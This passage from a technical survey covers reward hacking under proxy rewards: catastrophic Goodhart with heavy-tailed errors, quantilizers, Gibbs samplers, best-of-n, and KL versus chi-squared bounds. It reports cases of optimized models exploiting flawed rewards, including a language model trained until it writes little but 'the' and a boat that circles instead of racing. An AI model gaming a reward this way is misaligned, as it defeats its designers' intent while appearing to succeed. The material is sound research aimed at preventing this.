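Kwa and colleagues prove a similar split for a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random among all actions scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, average true utility returns to the base average if the errors have a heavy tail of a common, regular kind and the tail of true utility is sufficiently lighter. Average true utility grows without limit if utility has no upper bound and the tail of the error thins faster than any exponential. Laplace errors satisfy neither condition. Their companion theorem, that loosening a KL penalty raises true utility without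 bound, covers any error that is not heavy-tailed. Laplace errors qualify, but the optimal policy in the theorem is a Gibbs distribution, which ceases to exist at β = 1/b. The conclusion holds when the error's tail is light enough for a Gibbs distribution to exist at every β.

They also ran best-of-n on simulated rewards, with up to 65,536 draws. True utility had a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of only 1, so the proxy was good by ordinary standards. With normal errors, true utility rose throughout. With heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at around 100 or 1,000 draws in five of six settings, and much later in the sixth. With Lévy errors, whose tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, true utility never rose much above zero. The normal error in the worked example did no such damage, even though its variance was four times that of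 true utility.

### High reward at almost no KL divergence

A designer might hope to contain heavy-tailed error by limiting the KL divergence instead of fixing β. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed rewards rules this out as a guarantee, since for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy meets both. The construction takes a small amount of probability from everywhere and moves it to actions with extreme rewards:

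1. Choose a threshold t, and raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t.
2. The mean reward rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the outputs now earns over t.
3. The KL cost is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(r > t)), where P is the base probability.
4. Under a heavy tail, log(1/P(r > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises.

With P(r > t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and t = 10,000, the policy produces an extreme output one time in a thousand. This raises the mean reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exp(−t), it would require about 10 nats at either threshold. For light-tailed rewards, the paper proves that limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean reward.

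The theorem also applies to language models, because a model builds a text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the heavy tail comes from error and true utility is light-tailed, the extra reward brings practically no extra utility. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

This result concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together under a fixed penalty, which could allow true utility to grow as well. They worry more about training that holds the divergence near a target. Under such training, a policy that already earns most of its reward from occasional exploits can gain more by making those exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

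To see whether this could happen in practice, they trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, on a reward with an artificial error that grew steeply with the number of times "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many instances of "the". By the end, it wrote little except "the", and its proxy reward exceeded one billion.

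Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, according to the paper, because a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. But clipping misspecifies the reward when true utility is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both losses exceed the clipping limit.

### Errors that depend on true utility

Independence protected the sampler in the examples with normal errors. To see how much work it does, differentiate the mean of V with respect to β. Raising β slightly changes each action's probability in proportion to how far its reward lies above the current average, which gives

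dE[V]/dβ = Cov(V, r) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X)

with all three quantities taken under the sampler's current distribution. If V and X are independent, the last term is zero and true utility cannot fall. In general, it starts to fall at the β where a higher score no longer goes with higher utility among the sampler's own outputs.

Unequal noise is enough to cause this, even when every distribution is normal. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers get scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers get scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The odds of a wrong answer against a correct one under Gibbs sampling are

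exp(β²(1.5² − 1²)/2 − 2β) = exp(0.625β² − 2β)

The difference in means raises the log-odds of a correct answer in proportion to β, while the difference in variances lowers them in proportion to β², so the second effect outweighs the first at large β. The share of correct answers rises from 50% at β = 0 to 83% at β = 1.6, then falls to 50% at β = 3.2 and 12% at β = 4.

Best-of-n has the same weakness, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They estimate the number of draws at which the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one:

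n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. The example gives n* = e⁸, or about 3,000. Under Faria and Smith's conversion from n to β, the highest scores likewise usually come from the bell curve with the larger variance, whether or not its answers are good.

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for best-of-n. If the error is normal but its spread varies with utility V, extreme scores come from the utility level with the noisiest scores. When that level is below average, best-of-n does worse than a random draw, which cannot happen when errors are independent of V. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

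Average utility can stay bounded however strict the selection, even if the error averages zero at every level of utility. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility V is a standard normal, the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and there is no error elsewhere. The highest scores then come almost entirely from actions with V below 1. Their footnote gives the limit of average utility as 0, but the correct value is 1, because among the noisy actions the highest scores still tend to come from those with the largest V. The corrected limit is still finite, so the example still shows that a zero average error cannot replace independence between error and utility.

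### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A light-tailed reward, such as a normal one, suggests that the error is also light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because extreme errors could in principle cancel out extreme utilities.

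In a direct search for token sequences that Starling overrates, the highest-scoring one had a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of more than 13 nats and would raise mean reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out others that are easier to exploit.

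Tail heaviness is hard to measure reliably. One measure is the tail index, which is zero for tails that thin exponentially and positive for heavy ones. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated this index for toxicity scores on 30,000 texts from each of four models. The estimates lay between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails, but they were an artifact of scores clustering near their maximum of 1. After Zhou converted the scores, which are probabilities, to log-odds, the estimates fell to zero or slightly below. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 31,000 prompts. Zhou also observes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds.

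Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree with Kwa and colleagues that open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers, so it would not affect best-of-n. But if the original reward is normally distributed, any power above 2 produces a heavy tail, and the Gibbs distribution no longer exists when the set of actions is unlimited. When they trained a model on these rewards with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With penalties that increase more steeply for large density ratios, a family that includes chi-squared regularization, the score rose and leveled off.

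A second experiment suggests that tails that are light under the base distribution may become heavier during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a reward model with raw token sequences, including ones that decode to nonsense. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, and a separate reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. Tests like those of Kwa and colleagues sample from a model that has not been trained to exploit the reward model, so they can miss a heavy tail that appears during such training.

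Gui and colleagues instead measured how the top scores relate to correctness. For 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt, they checked whether answers in the top eighth of scores were correct more often than average. They were in 59 of the 65 combinations, and all six exceptions involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two draws and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, it fell from the first extra draw, by up to 17 points. One of these three was a Starling 7B model, from the family that Kwa and colleagues had found light-tailed on general text. Light tails did not prevent the decline, because the model gave high scores to wrong programs.

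Two studies bear on whether the scores alone can serve as a warning. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the tail of the scores for each prompt and select more cautiously when it is heavy. For scores between 0 and 1, they call a tail heavy when many answers lie near the maximum, which is a different property from the one in the theorems above. They report that this method gives better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Gui and colleagues found that a different measure of the scores' upper tail, also computed without correctness labels, did worse than chance at predicting where limiting the number of draws would help. Their own measure, which uses the labels, predicted this almost perfectly, but so did a reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

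### How many times true utility can turn

If true utility rises with β and then falls, a designer wants to stop at the peak, which is easier if there is only one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents a theorem that expected true utility changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The theorem covers selection methods with a single strength setting, where a higher setting always shifts probability towards higher scores in a regular way. Gibbs sampling qualifies, with β as the setting, and so does best-of-n, with n.

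The slope of true utility at the bottom and top of the range of scores determines which of four patterns occurs:

| Pattern | Slope at the lowest scores | Slope at the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | up | up |
| Reward hacking: rises, then falls | up | down |
| "Reward grokking": falls, then rises | down | up |
| Immediate decline | down | down |

Yano and colleagues find the same four patterns for best-of-n on problems with checkable answers. Whether accuracy rises or falls as n first increases depends on whether a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one. At large n, the direction depends on whether the scores of correct or wrong answers have the heavier upper tail.

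The theorem's only stated requirement on true utility is that it be bounded and non-negative, which the paper justifies by noting that people give ratings on finite scales, but this requirement is not enough. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and true utility is 1 for scores from 0.3 to 0.8 and from 0.99 upward, and 0 otherwise. As β increases, the Gibbs sampler's mean true utility changes direction twice: it rises from 0.51 to 0.53 near β = 1, falls to 0.19 near β = 16, and then rises to 0.63 by β = 100. Smoothing the jumps in true utility slightly would not remove these turns.

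The missing condition concerns the curve of average true utility against proxy score. Gui and colleagues prove that, as n grows in best-of-n, expected true utility changes direction no more often than this curve does, so a curve with one peak gives at most one turning point. The same holds for Gibbs sampling as the temperature falls. Whether a real reward model's curve has only one peak is an empirical question. It does if the proxy is accurate on ordinary answers and exploitable only at the highest scores. It does not if a band of exploits scores below a band of excellent answers, and a designer who stops optimizing at the first peak in true utility will then never reach the excellent answers.

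### Finding the peak

The same paper offers an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing the setting. It needs a sample of answers with both their proxy scores and their true scores, and proceeds as follows:

1. Replace each proxy score with its percentile, so that scores run evenly from 0 to 1.
2. Write the rate at which expected true utility changes with the setting as an average over the sample.
3. Solve for the setting at which this rate is zero, by a standard root-finding method such as bisection.

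For soft best-of-n with a fixed number of draws, the rate is the covariance between true utility and percentile among the selected answers, the same quantity as in the derivative above. The algorithm then tunes the inverse temperature. When this is zero, soft best-of-n returns a random draw from the base model, which is the right choice if the proxy is misleading throughout.

HedgeTune can also tune the paper's variant of best-of-n with a random number of draws, called Best-of-Poisson. The number of draws is one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. The chance that all of them fall below percentile u is u · exp(−μ(1 − u)), so the method multiplies the base probability of an answer at percentile u by

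(1 + μu) · exp(−μ(1 − u))

When Best-of-Poisson and a Gibbs sampler that uses the percentile as its reward are matched to the same average percentile, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher. This Gibbs sampler behaves very differently from one that uses raw scores, because exploits 5 and 20 standard deviations above the mean both have percentiles near the top. Best-of-Poisson can multiply the probability of either exploit by at most μ + 1, and the percentile-based Gibbs sampler by little more than β once β is large. Using percentiles therefore removes the danger from heavy tails, but it also treats a superb answer as barely better than a very good one.

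A synthetic test used 60,000 answers to one prompt. The paper's proxy matched true utility except in the top few percent of answers, where higher scores meant lower utility. When the error was confined to the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true utility than plain best-of-n from roughly 50 draws onward. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for true utility. Where true utility peaked and then fell, tuning avoided the decline.

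True scores are the hardest input to obtain, so the paper suggests collecting them once, from a stronger language model acting as judge or from a reward model too slow for everyday use. Any exploit that works on both the judge and the proxy will still affect the result. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no true scores. They fit two bell curves to the proxy scores, treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stop near the estimated n*. The rule assumes that correct answers score higher on average, which is false when wrong answers dominate the high scores from the start, as in the three code-writing cases that declined immediately.

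Even good labels only provide information about the answers that were sampled. Gui and colleagues show that if two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, best-of-n gives nearly the same results with both until n approaches 1/δ. A sample of 1,000 labeled answers can therefore support a decision about best-of-100. It is much less informative about a Gibbs sampler on raw scores, because a one-in-a-million exploit can dominate that sampler's output.

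## Worst-case bounds for Gibbs samplers, quantilizers and chi-squared policies

Designers who can't find every exploit by sampling can try instead to limit the harm that an undiscovered exploit does. The most direct way is to limit the density ratio, w(a) = π(a)/π₀(a). Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that action a causes, whether or not anyone has thought of it, and let M be the agent's largest density ratio. Then

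E_π[c] = Σ π₀(a) w(a) c(a) ≤ M · E_π₀[c]

If actions drawn from the base distribution cause $10 of harm per decision on average and M is 50, the agent causes at most $500 of harm per decision on average. The limit covers every kind of harm at once. Average harm reaches the limit when only the action with the largest ratio does any harm.

### Taylor's bound for quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers are based on this inequality. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. A maximizer might cause a crash because its goal doesn't penalize one.

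A q-quantilizer, which draws from the top fraction q of the base distribution, gives each action it keeps probability π₀(a)/q and each one it discards probability zero. An action on the boundary gets the probability left over, which is at most π₀(a)/q. So M = 1/q, and

E_π[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_π₀[c]

Under Taylor's 2016 bound, an agent that samples from the top fraction q of a human's actions is at most 1/q times as likely as the human to cause a disaster. If a human trader has a one in 10 million chance of causing a crash on a given day, an agent that draws from the top 1% of that trader's plans has at most a one in 100,000 chance. Best-of-n satisfies the same bound with n in place of 1/q, because it makes no action more than n times as likely.

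In the boat example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only the fast lap and circling. It circles 1% of the time and has a mean true utility of 1.98, whereas the Gibbs sampler's never exceeds 1.18. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer always circles. The bound still holds, but it allows a thousandfold increase, which is enough to make circling certain.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the bound in terms of performance. Suppose the proxy never underestimates an action's true utility, and overestimates it by at most k on average under the base distribution. Then the quantilizer's mean true utility is at least its mean proxy reward minus k/q. No other agent with the same largest density ratio has a better guarantee. For any such agent, an adversary can make mean true utility k/q lower than mean proxy reward by putting all the error on the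 action whose probability the agent raised by the largest factor. The quantilizer has the highest mean proxy reward among these agents, so its guarantee is the best.

If the proxy can underrate actions, large overestimates and underestimates can cancel on average under the base distribution, and the quantilizer may keep the overrated actions and discard the underrated ones. If underestimates are at most c, the guarantee weakens by a further (1 − q)c/q. If underestimates are unbounded but overestimates are bounded, Carey shows that either imitating the base distribution or maximizing the proxy has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If both are unbounded, only imitation has any guarantee.

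Carey also tested quantilizers on three games, using human play as the base distribution. The proxies rewarded a car for being far to the right and a one-legged robot for leaning forward. In pinball the proxy was the score, but the designer disapproved of trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximize these proxies exploited all three and got less true reward than the quantilizers. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation on the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and at pinball. Only pinball met the conditions of the theorem. The quantilizers tested were networks trained on a limited number of games, so they only approximated those in the theorem.

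### The same bound for a Gibbs sampler

A Gibbs sampler's density ratio is exp(β r(a))/Z, where Z is the base average of exp(βr). If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, Z is at least exp(β r_min), so no ratio exceeds

M ≤ exp(βR), where R = r_max − r_min

The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z is at least exp(β r̄), where r̄ is the base distribution's mean reward. This gives a tighter bound, M ≤ exp(β(r_max − r̄)). For the boat at β = 1, the new bound is 49, compared with 55 from the earlier formula, and the true ratio for circling is 45.

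A 1% quantilizer caps the density ratio at 100. To guarantee the same cap for a Gibbs sampler from the reward range R alone, designers need β ≤ 4.6/R. Doubling β squares the cap, to 10,000, so lowering the temperature a little weakens the guarantee a lot. The quantilizer's cap requires no knowledge of R. When rewards have no upper limit, a Gibbs sampler has no cap at any β above zero, because a high enough reward can make the density ratio arbitrarily large.

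### A million sentences and one bad one

A comment in a forum discussion of KL penalties illustrates the difference with an example of a million normal sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Suppose all the sentences are equally likely under the base distribution, the normal rewards are accurate, and the adversarial sentence is worthless.

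An agent that keeps only sentences scoring above 99 has about 10,000 normal ones left and the bad one, so it picks the bad one about once in 10,000 draws. For a Gibbs sampler, the bad sentence has weight exp(100,000β), and the normal ones together have about 1,000,000 × exp(50β) when β is small. The two are equal when

β = ln(1,000,000) / (100,000 − 50) ≈ 0.000138

At this β, the best normal sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, since exp(100β) is 1.014. The sampler already outputs the bad sentence half the time, while β is still too small to favor good sentences in any useful way.

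| Method | Chance of the bad sentence | Mean reward of normal sentences drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Keep scores above 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5 |
| Gibbs, β = 0.000046 | 1 in 10,000 | 50.04 |
| Gibbs, β = 0.000138 | 1 in 2 | 50.12 |
| Gibbs, β = 1, rewards clipped at 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 |

At the same risk, the quantilizer's sentences are almost twice as good as the Gibbs sampler's. Clipping rewards at 100 removes nearly all of this difference, but the designer has to know how high genuine rewards can go. The range formula exp(βR) can be very pessimistic. It gives e¹⁰⁰ for the clipped sampler, whose true density ratio for the bad sentence is only 100 because many normal sentences also have rewards near the maximum.

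The Gibbs sampler does so badly here because it gets the highest mean proxy reward possible for its KL divergence from the base, which it does by favoring whichever actions raise the score most, including exploits. It maximizes J = E[r] − KL/β, so another distribution with the same KL can't have a higher mean reward. The quantilizer that keeps only scores above 99 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A Gibbs sampler with the same divergence picks the bad sentence 38% of the time, which gives it a mean proxy reward of about 38,000, against 109.5 for the quantilizer.

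### Optimal play against an adversary who changes the reward

Another line of work seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning rewards an agent for randomness as well as for its score, which leads to Gibbs sampling from a uniform base. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) argues that this is equivalent to a game in which an adversary chooses the reward function. An agent that always takes one action loses heavily if the adversary makes that action worthless, just as a player who always plays rock is easy to beat at rock-paper-scissors.

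Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which changes the adversary may make when the agent pays a KL penalty. Write X(a) for the amount by which the proxy overrates an action, so that V = r − X. The adversary may choose any errors that satisfy

Σ π₀(a) exp(β X(a)) ≤ 1

The proof takes two lines. For any policy π,

β E_π[X] − KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[log(π₀ exp(βX) / π)] ≤ log Σ π₀(a) exp(β X(a))

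because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. If the sum is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the average error is at most KL/β. Mean true utility is therefore at least E_π[r] − KL(π‖π₀)/β, which is J(π). The adversary can push it down to exactly J(π) by choosing X(a) = (1/β) log(π(a)/π₀(a)). The Gibbs distribution maximizes J, so no policy has a better guarantee against this adversary.

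These worst-case errors for the Gibbs sampler give every action the same true utility, (1/β) log Z, so Brekelmans and colleagues describe the agent as indifferent between its actions. The sampler therefore hedges against the possibility that the differences in proxy reward between actions are entirely error, but only when the errors are small enough to satisfy the condition.

### How large an error the guarantee allows

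Every term in the condition is positive, so each must be at most 1 on its own. For a single action this means

X(a) ≤ ln(1/π₀(a)) / β

The adversary can overrate an action with a base probability of one in a million by at most 13.8 at β = 1 and 2.8 at β = 5. In the sentence example, the limit at β = 1 is also 13.8, but the actual error is 100,000, which is outside the adversary's set.

Even errors below this limit may fall outside the set, because the whole sum must be at most 1. By the same inequality for averages, the errors must average zero or less under the base distribution, so an adversary who makes one action worse than its score has to make others better than theirs. If the proxy overrates one action and is exact everywhere else, the sum exceeds 1 at every β above zero, and the theorem as stated doesn't apply.

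It can be extended to any error by subtracting a constant:

E_π[V] ≥ J(π) − (1/β) log E_π₀[exp(βX)]

For the boat, this guarantees a true utility of at least 1.06 at β = 1, where the actual value is 1.18, and at least 0.20 at β = 2, where the actual value is 0.51. Normally distributed errors with variance σ² reduce the guarantee by βσ²/2, even if they depend on true utility. Heavy-tailed errors make the last term infinite, so neither the guarantee nor the Gibbs distribution exists.

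For a single exploit among N otherwise accurate actions, the guarantee falls only slightly until βX reaches about ln N. Beyond that, each further unit of overestimation lowers it by nearly one unit. If the exploit is truly worth as much as an ordinary action, the sampler also starts choosing it more than half the time at this point. The robustness theorem and the million-sentence example therefore agree that the guarantee is useful only while the sampler still mostly chooses other actions.

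Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a similar result for an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. Their adversary can't lower the reward of any action very far, and they stress that robustness requires a relatively large entropy coefficient, which means a small β. In one demonstration, a robot arm trained with the entropy bonus learned many routes for pushing a puck to a goal. When they added an obstacle, some of those routes still worked, whereas an ordinary agent's single route almost always hit it. This demonstration shows robustness to a changed environment, but it doesn't involve an error that the agent has been rewarded for finding.

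The 2021 paper also says that the method is not robust to the reward it trains on. Brekelmans and colleagues trace this odd conclusion to the use of entropy. An entropy bonus amounts to giving every action a base weight of 1, so with no error the sum above equals the number of actions. That exceeds 1, which leaves the unchanged reward outside the set. If the base weights are instead probabilities that add up to 1, the set includes the unchanged reward, and stronger regularization brings more robustness, as one would expect.

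### Weights that grow linearly with reward

The exponential in the Gibbs formula comes from the KL penalty, so a different penalty changes it. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared distance of the density ratio from 1:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(a) (w(a) − 1)²

An agent that maximizes E[r] − χ²/(2β) has the density ratio

w(a) = max(0, β (r(a) − λ))

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Here β is the inverse of the penalty's strength, as it was for the KL penalty. The weight rises in a straight line with reward, and actions scoring below λ get none. The largest ratio is at most 1 + β(r_max − r̄), while the limit for a Gibbs sampler is exp(β(r_max − r̄)).

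| β | Gibbs: chance of circling | Gibbs: mean true utility | Chi-squared: chance of circling | Chi-squared: mean true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 1.18 | 0.5% | 1.18 |
| 2 | 64.6% | 0.51 | 0.9% | 1.27 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.00 | 4.0% | 1.92 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.00 | 30.7% | 1.39 |

The same β applies different amounts of pressure under the two penalties, so the fair comparison is between the best values in each column. In the boat example, these are 1.18 for the Gibbs sampler and 1.92 for the chi-squared policy. The chi-squared policy gives a designer much more room for error in choosing β, but above β = 333 it also circles every time.

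The straight line has a useful consequence. As long as no action's weight reaches zero, w(a) = 1 + β(r(a) − r̄), and mean true utility is exactly

E_π[V] = E_π₀[V] + β Cov(r, V)

with the covariance taken under the base distribution. If the proxy correlates positively with true utility on ordinary behavior, this policy improves on the base, whatever the errors look like. A Gibbs sampler's true utility has the same slope at β = 0, but its slope then depends on the covariance among its own outputs, which exploits can turn negative.

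In the sentence example, the formula applies up to β = 0.02. At that value, the chi-squared policy picks the bad sentence about once in 500 draws and has a mean true utility of 66.5, compared with 50 for the Gibbs sampler and 99.5 for the quantilizer. The policy's weights grow linearly with reward, so an exploit that scores a thousand times higher than anything else still gets a large weight.

### What a correlation guarantees

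Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound for any policy, not only for chi-squared ones. They call a proxy ρ-correlated if its correlation with true utility under the base distribution is ρ > 0, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing it brings less true utility than the base. Let p be the rise in mean proxy reward, measured in base standard deviations. Then the rise in true utility, in its own standard deviations, is at least

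(p − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ

Their training objective is therefore the proxy reward minus a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The multiple is smaller when the correlation is stronger.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the exact worst case over all rewards with that correlation:

ρp − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − p²)

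The newer formula is a better target for training because it measures exactly how badly a policy could do. But both formulas are positive under the same condition, p² > (1 − ρ²)χ², so the newer one does not certify any policy that the older one could not.

The condition becomes very demanding for a cold Gibbs sampler. If rewards under the base distribution follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then p = βσ and χ² = exp(β²σ²) − 1. This gives the following requirements:

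| βσ | Rise in proxy reward (p) | √χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.3 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3 | 90 | 0.9994 |

A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% needs a correlation of about 0.96 on the same rewards. For these policies, correlation by itself is a weak safeguard because the adversary can still place the errors on the actions the agent is likely to choose.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and chi-squared penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and tomato watering, and in training a language model. Without a penalty, the optimized policies all did worse than the base policy. In the language model test, where a larger reward model stood in for true utility, the base policy scored 16.37, the policy optimized without a penalty 9.16, the one with a KL penalty 16.81 and the one with a chi-squared penalty 16.94. The gap between the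 two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, 0.27. In most of the other tests, chi-squared did as well as KL or better, with its clearest advantage in tomato watering. But the researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which designers can't do in practice.

Liu and colleagues instead chose the assumed correlation by its effect on the worst-case score. Their policies had better worst-case returns than the 2024 method's and comparable true rewards, but they were trained on the worst-case score. They found that the 2024 method's agents sometimes visited situations that the base policy never reaches. A correlation measured under the base policy doesn't limit the error in those situations, and neither theorem applies.

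Rare actions that the base distribution does include cause a similar measurement problem. The bad sentence lowers the correlation across all sentences to 0.28. A random sample of 10,000 sentences has a 99% chance of omitting it, in which case the measured correlation would be 1.

### The price of an imperfect reward model

How well could any method do? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer this for methods that draw answers from a base model and score them. They assume that the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base distribution is ε. For a policy π, let C be its average density ratio, which equals 1 + χ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average error among the policy's own outputs:

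E_π[|X|] ≤ √C · ε

So the chi-squared divergence is the natural quantity to control when designers know the average squared error. A few actions can still have huge errors, but the policy can't concentrate on them without raising C.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid a loss of this size. For any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a true utility and a reward model with error ε for which the method falls at least ε√C/4 short of some policy whose average density ratio is at most C. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are excellent, so that a policy that always gives an excellent answer requires C = 100. With ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method may fall 0.25 short of that policy, however much computation it uses.

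Best-of-n does worse than this limit. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one is good, but best-of-n's density ratio can reach n, so the possible error grows as ε√n. The paper constructs problems where the loss grows at that rate, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best choice of n, the loss is only guaranteed to shrink as ε^(2/3), while the lower bound shrinks as ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001. However, a well-chosen n is nearly optimal when the policy that best-of-n is compared with never has a density ratio much above its average.

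Their alternative samples from the chi-squared policy:

1. Draw n answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights max(0, β(r − λ)) average 1 over these answers.
3. Go through the answers in random order, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first answer accepted.

With a suitable β, the loss matches the lower bound up to a constant. Once n is large enough, more draws can still reduce performance, but not below the guarantee. The number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion to βR, because the largest density ratio does. Sampling from a Gibbs distribution in the same way can take about exp(βR) draws, which is 485 million at βR = 20. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for some problems, no choice of β gives the Gibbs distribution the optimal guarantee.

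The researchers tested the chi-squared method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 8,192 draws per question. On grade-school mathematics with the small model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%. The chi-squared method had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of question set and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also tuned β but kept n fixed, which favored the chi-squared method. They suspect that the differences were small because each answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is already close to optimal in that case.

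### Should an agent that knows its uncertainty simply maximize?

All of these methods rank actions by a score known to be wrong. One objection is that the agent should instead correct the score by estimating each action's expected true utility, given the proxy reward and everything known about how the proxy fails, and then take the best action. A random mixture's expected utility is the weighted average of its actions' expected utilities, so if the agent's beliefs are right, no mixture can beat the best single action.

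In the sentence example, an agent that knows rewards above 100 are errors picks the best normal sentence and gets a utility of 100, which is more than any sampler in the table gets. Suppose instead the agent thinks the extreme sentence might really be worth 100,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. It then picks that sentence if it puts the chance of 100,000 above 0.1%. Since the sentence is in fact bad, raising the agent's estimate from 0.05% to 0.2% takes it from safe to failing every time, and no data on normal sentences can show which estimate is right. The agent's corrected score is still a proxy, so maximizing it selects for errors in the correction.

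The quantilizer's bound needs no such figure, only a limit k on the base distribution's average harm. Under that limit alone, always choosing a sentence that has a one-in-a-million probability in the base distribution could cause a million times k in harm, because all of the distribution's harm might come from that sentence. Drawing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times k on average. Randomizing therefore makes sense for designers who trust an average over ordinary behavior more than their beliefs about extreme cases. They can also rank actions by the corrected score and still cap the density ratio.

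Randomizing can also help an agent that has several attempts, by making up for missing memory rather than for an error in the reward. Eysenbach and Levine consider an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds but can't remember which options have failed. Suppose one option is right with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A maximizer that always tries the likelier one may never finish. The best rule chooses each option with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, which gives 0.75 and 0.25, and needs 1.6 attempts on average. An agent that remembers its failures tries the likelier option first and then the other, and needs 1.1 on average.

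### Where a trusted base distribution comes from

Any bound stated in terms of the base distribution is only as good as that distribution. Carey used recordings of people playing as the base distribution, and a comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests using a language model before any reinforcement learning. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the same forum, calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, partly because of the base distribution.

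An accurate model of a person can be too predictable to be useful. If it is nearly certain what the person will do, the top 1% of the model's distribution consists of small variations on that action or of the model's mistakes. One proposed remedy is to have people deliberately randomize when giving demonstrations. Another is to model the ideas that a person might have started from, since people often fail to take a good action only because they didn't think of it.

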